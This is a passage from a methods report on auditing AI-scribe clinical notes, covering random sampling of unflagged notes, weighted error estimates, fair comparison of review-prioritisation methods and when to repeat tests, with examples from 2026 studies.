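A clean audit is therefore weak evidence of safety. If the unflagged notes contained 28 serious errors, the chance of finding none would be 0.9²⁸, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, a clean audit is compatible with up to about 28 errors, or about 41 if reviewers catch only 70% of the errors in the notes they read. The team would have to read about 280 notes to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the eight faulty ones.

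The team weights each error the audit finds by the inverse of the sampling probability. That probability is 90/900, or 0.1, so each error found represents about 10 errors among the unflagged notes. An error in a flagged note counts once, because reviewers read all the flagged notes.

The weights matter more when the team samples some notes more heavily than others. Suppose it reads 60 of 300 unflagged notes with prescriptions and 30 of the other 600, and finds two errors, both in notes with prescriptions. Each sampled note with a prescription stands for 5 notes, so the estimate is 10 errors. Treating all 90 notes as one equal sample would give 20. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) used such weights to check documents that software had redacted to hide people's race. The plan was to review 80 of 2,081 short documents and 20 of 2,798 long ones, so each short document stood for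 about 26 and each long one for about 140.

The software's own predictions can make the estimate more precise. Suppose its predicted chances of a serious error add up to 5 across the 900 unflagged notes and to 0.8 across the 90 in the sample. If the audit finds one serious error, that is 0.2 more than predicted. Multiplying this difference by 10 and adding the result to 5 gives an estimate of 7 serious errors. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that estimates of this kind are right on average even if the predictions are poor. The team must fix the sampling probabilities in advance and must not use a note's audit result to make the prediction for that note.

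The closest published example of such an audit is of a public chatbot for people with Parkinson's disease. In *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026), a language model rated all 2,035 conversations from 129 days of use. Reviewers checked the conversations that the model had flagged or users had disliked, and confirmed five critical failures. Two neurologists then split the review of 100 random conversations from the 1,803 that the model had rated "good", and found critical errors in four.

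Each of those 100 conversations represents about 18, so the four errors found in them suggest about 72 in the whole "good" group, with a plausible range from 29 to 177. Lange and colleagues warn against adding the two counts, which come from different samples. Even so, the flags probably led reviewers to only a small share of the critical errors. All four errors in the audit concerned medicines, such as confusing a levodopa preparation with selegiline, while three of the five failures found earlier were poor responses to users with suicidal thoughts.

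### When the team looks only at flagged cases

In the worked example, a team that measured only flagged notes would find that reviewers had removed 8.4 of 12 serious errors, or 70%. The true figure is 8.4 of 20, or 42%, because the software missed eight other serious errors that the team's results would not include.

Published evaluations can also miss harmful answers that an automatic check accepts. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), an automatic grader marked 78 of 1,664 answers wrong, and an oncologist judged the clinical importance of those 78. The oncologist also reviewed 38 pairs in which rewording the question changed whether the answer was right. The oncologist would not have seen a harmful answer that the grader had accepted under both wordings.

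The problem gets worse if the team uses reviewers' verdicts to improve the software. CHECK, the system that Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues built for questions about clinical trials, uses expert feedback to refine both its database and its classifier. But the experts never see a false answer that both parts accept, so they can't correct it.

For example, if a hospital's linker doesn't recognise a local abbreviation for penicillin allergy, the software never flags errors involving that abbreviation, so reviewers never see them and the new training data contain no examples. The hospital then has no confirmed errors of that type on record, so the team may lower its estimate of the risk. If the team also trains the software on unflagged notes as examples of correct text, the software learns to accept these errors.

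Feeding audit findings back into the system breaks this cycle, because the audit sample includes notes regardless of how the software rated them. The team should keep some audited notes out of training so that it can use them to measure how well the retrained system works.

### Comparing methods at equal reviewer time

Reviewing flagged notes will nearly always remove more errors than doing nothing. To find out whether the terminology checks and the risk ranking are worth having, a hospital has to compare them with other uses of the same reviewer time:

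| Method | What reviewers read |
|---|---|
| No review | Nothing |
| Random review | Whole notes, chosen at random |
| Model confidence | Statements that the writing model is least sure of |
| Terminology flags alone | Flags from the SNOMED CT checks, in random order |
| Full method | Flags from all the checks, ranked by harm prevented per minute |

Every method that uses reviewers gets the same number of reviewer minutes, including time spent opening notes and dismissing false flags. The treating clinician's usual signature should follow either every method or none. All the methods start from copies of the same notes, and reviewers rotate between methods without seeing the same note twice. Other people, who don't know which method produced which copy, then look for errors in the final text, and the team compares the harm remaining under each method.

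If terminology flags do no better than random review, they aren't helping reviewers find errors. The ranking and the extra checks are worth the extra work only if the full method does better than terminology flags alone.

The comparison needs many serious errors. If the full method removes 42% of them and another method removes 30%, each would have to be tested on about 250 serious errors for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the two groups of errors are independent. Testing every method on the same notes may reduce that number, but a hospital with 20 serious errors per 1,000 notes would probably still have to add planted errors.

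Model confidence is the simplest alternative to the combined check, but it can miss errors that the model makes confidently. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested this on financial questions. When reviewers could check 20% of the answers, methods based on the model's output caught 7% to 25% of its confident errors, compared with the 20% that random selection would catch. Methods that used the model's internal signals caught 26% to 40%.

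No published study appears to have compared all five methods. The closest is *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (2026), by Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, who all work at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. They used the records of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Each time a patient's treatment changed, GPT-5-mini decided whether a new line of therapy, or stage of treatment, had begun. Their own method groups similar decisions and counts how often clinicians have overturned the model's decisions in each group. It then sends reviewers the patients whose decisions have the least support.

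They simulated review on many groups of 100 patients. The first column of results follows from their published accuracy figures:

| How the method chose patients | Patients with a mistake left after 28 reviews | Reviews needed to leave at most 5 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 21.5 | 82 |
| By the model's own confidence | 16.1 | 62 |
| By clinicians' earlier corrections | 10.5 | 45 |
| With perfect knowledge of the mistakes | 4.6 | 30 |

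The model's confidence helped less because it hardly varied. GPT-5-mini gave 96% of its decisions at least 8 out of 10.

This is good evidence that the choice of cases matters, but Oni and colleagues gave each method the same number of patients rather than the same amount of review time. Both the confidence method and their own tend to select patients with long treatment histories, which probably take longer to review. The simulation also assumed that the clinicians' answers were always right and that all mistakes were equally serious, and it did not use SNOMED CT.

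A trial with real reviewers also has to measure what they change. In a small study of *CARE* (2026), software that flags possible errors in medical summaries, three clinicians each reviewed 25 documents. They edited 51% of the flagged sentences and a similar share of the unflagged ones, so the flags may have had little influence on where they edited. When clinicians used the software, an omission counted as identified if the software displayed it, even if the clinician did nothing about it. Checking the final text avoids that problem.

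### When to repeat the tests

The tests to repeat depend on what has changed:

- **New scribe model or prompt:** people have to read a fresh sample of notes, because the new version may make different mistakes.
- **New terminology release or linker:** the team can rerun the software on the stored test set and look only at the verdicts that changed.
- **New clinic or specialty:** the team needs real notes from that clinic, because its vocabulary and its errors may differ. In the census by Fox and colleagues, the same three scribes produced errors in 43.4% of notes on recorded British primary-care consultations and 28.3% on American outpatient visits.
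- **New reviewers or a new review screen:** the team should measure the reviewers' catch rate again.

A hospital may not know that its scribe has changed. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three products they tested. One precaution is to put the same recorded consultations through the scribe every week and look for unexpected changes in the notes.

Some signs in routine use should also prompt a new test:

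- The number of flags per note rises or falls sharply.
- Reviewers confirm a much larger or smaller share of flags than before.
- The software marks more statements as "not checkable".
- Reviewers spend much less time on each flag or miss more planted errors.
- An audit, a pharmacist or a patient finds a serious error that the software did not flag.

Fewer flags may mean that the scribe has improved, but they may also mean that the linker has stopped recognising some of the terms.

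Performance may change even when the figures stay steady. In the Parkinson's study, the share of conversations rated "good" stayed between 86% and 90% every month, yet the audit found critical errors from November to February. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proves mathematically that, in general, past audits and current scores cannot put a limit on today's error rate without some assumption about how fast that rate can change.

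Deng makes such an assumption explicit. The method adds an allowance to the audited error rate, and the allowance grows as the evidence ages. For example, if an audit puts the upper limit at 2% and the team allows 0.1 percentage points a week, the limit after ten weeks is 3%. Once the limit passes the level the hospital accepts, people have to review those cases again until new audits bring it down. In Deng's simulations on financial data, too few audits delayed automation, while very frequent audits eventually increased the total workload.

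Regular small audits can add up to stronger evidence. If a team checks 90 of a month's 900 unflagged notes and finds no serious errors, the result is still compatible with about 28 serious errors among the 900, or 3% of the notes. After three such months, the combined results are compatible with about 28 among 2,700 notes, or 1%. The team can pool the months only if the scribe, the software and the patients stayed much the same throughout.
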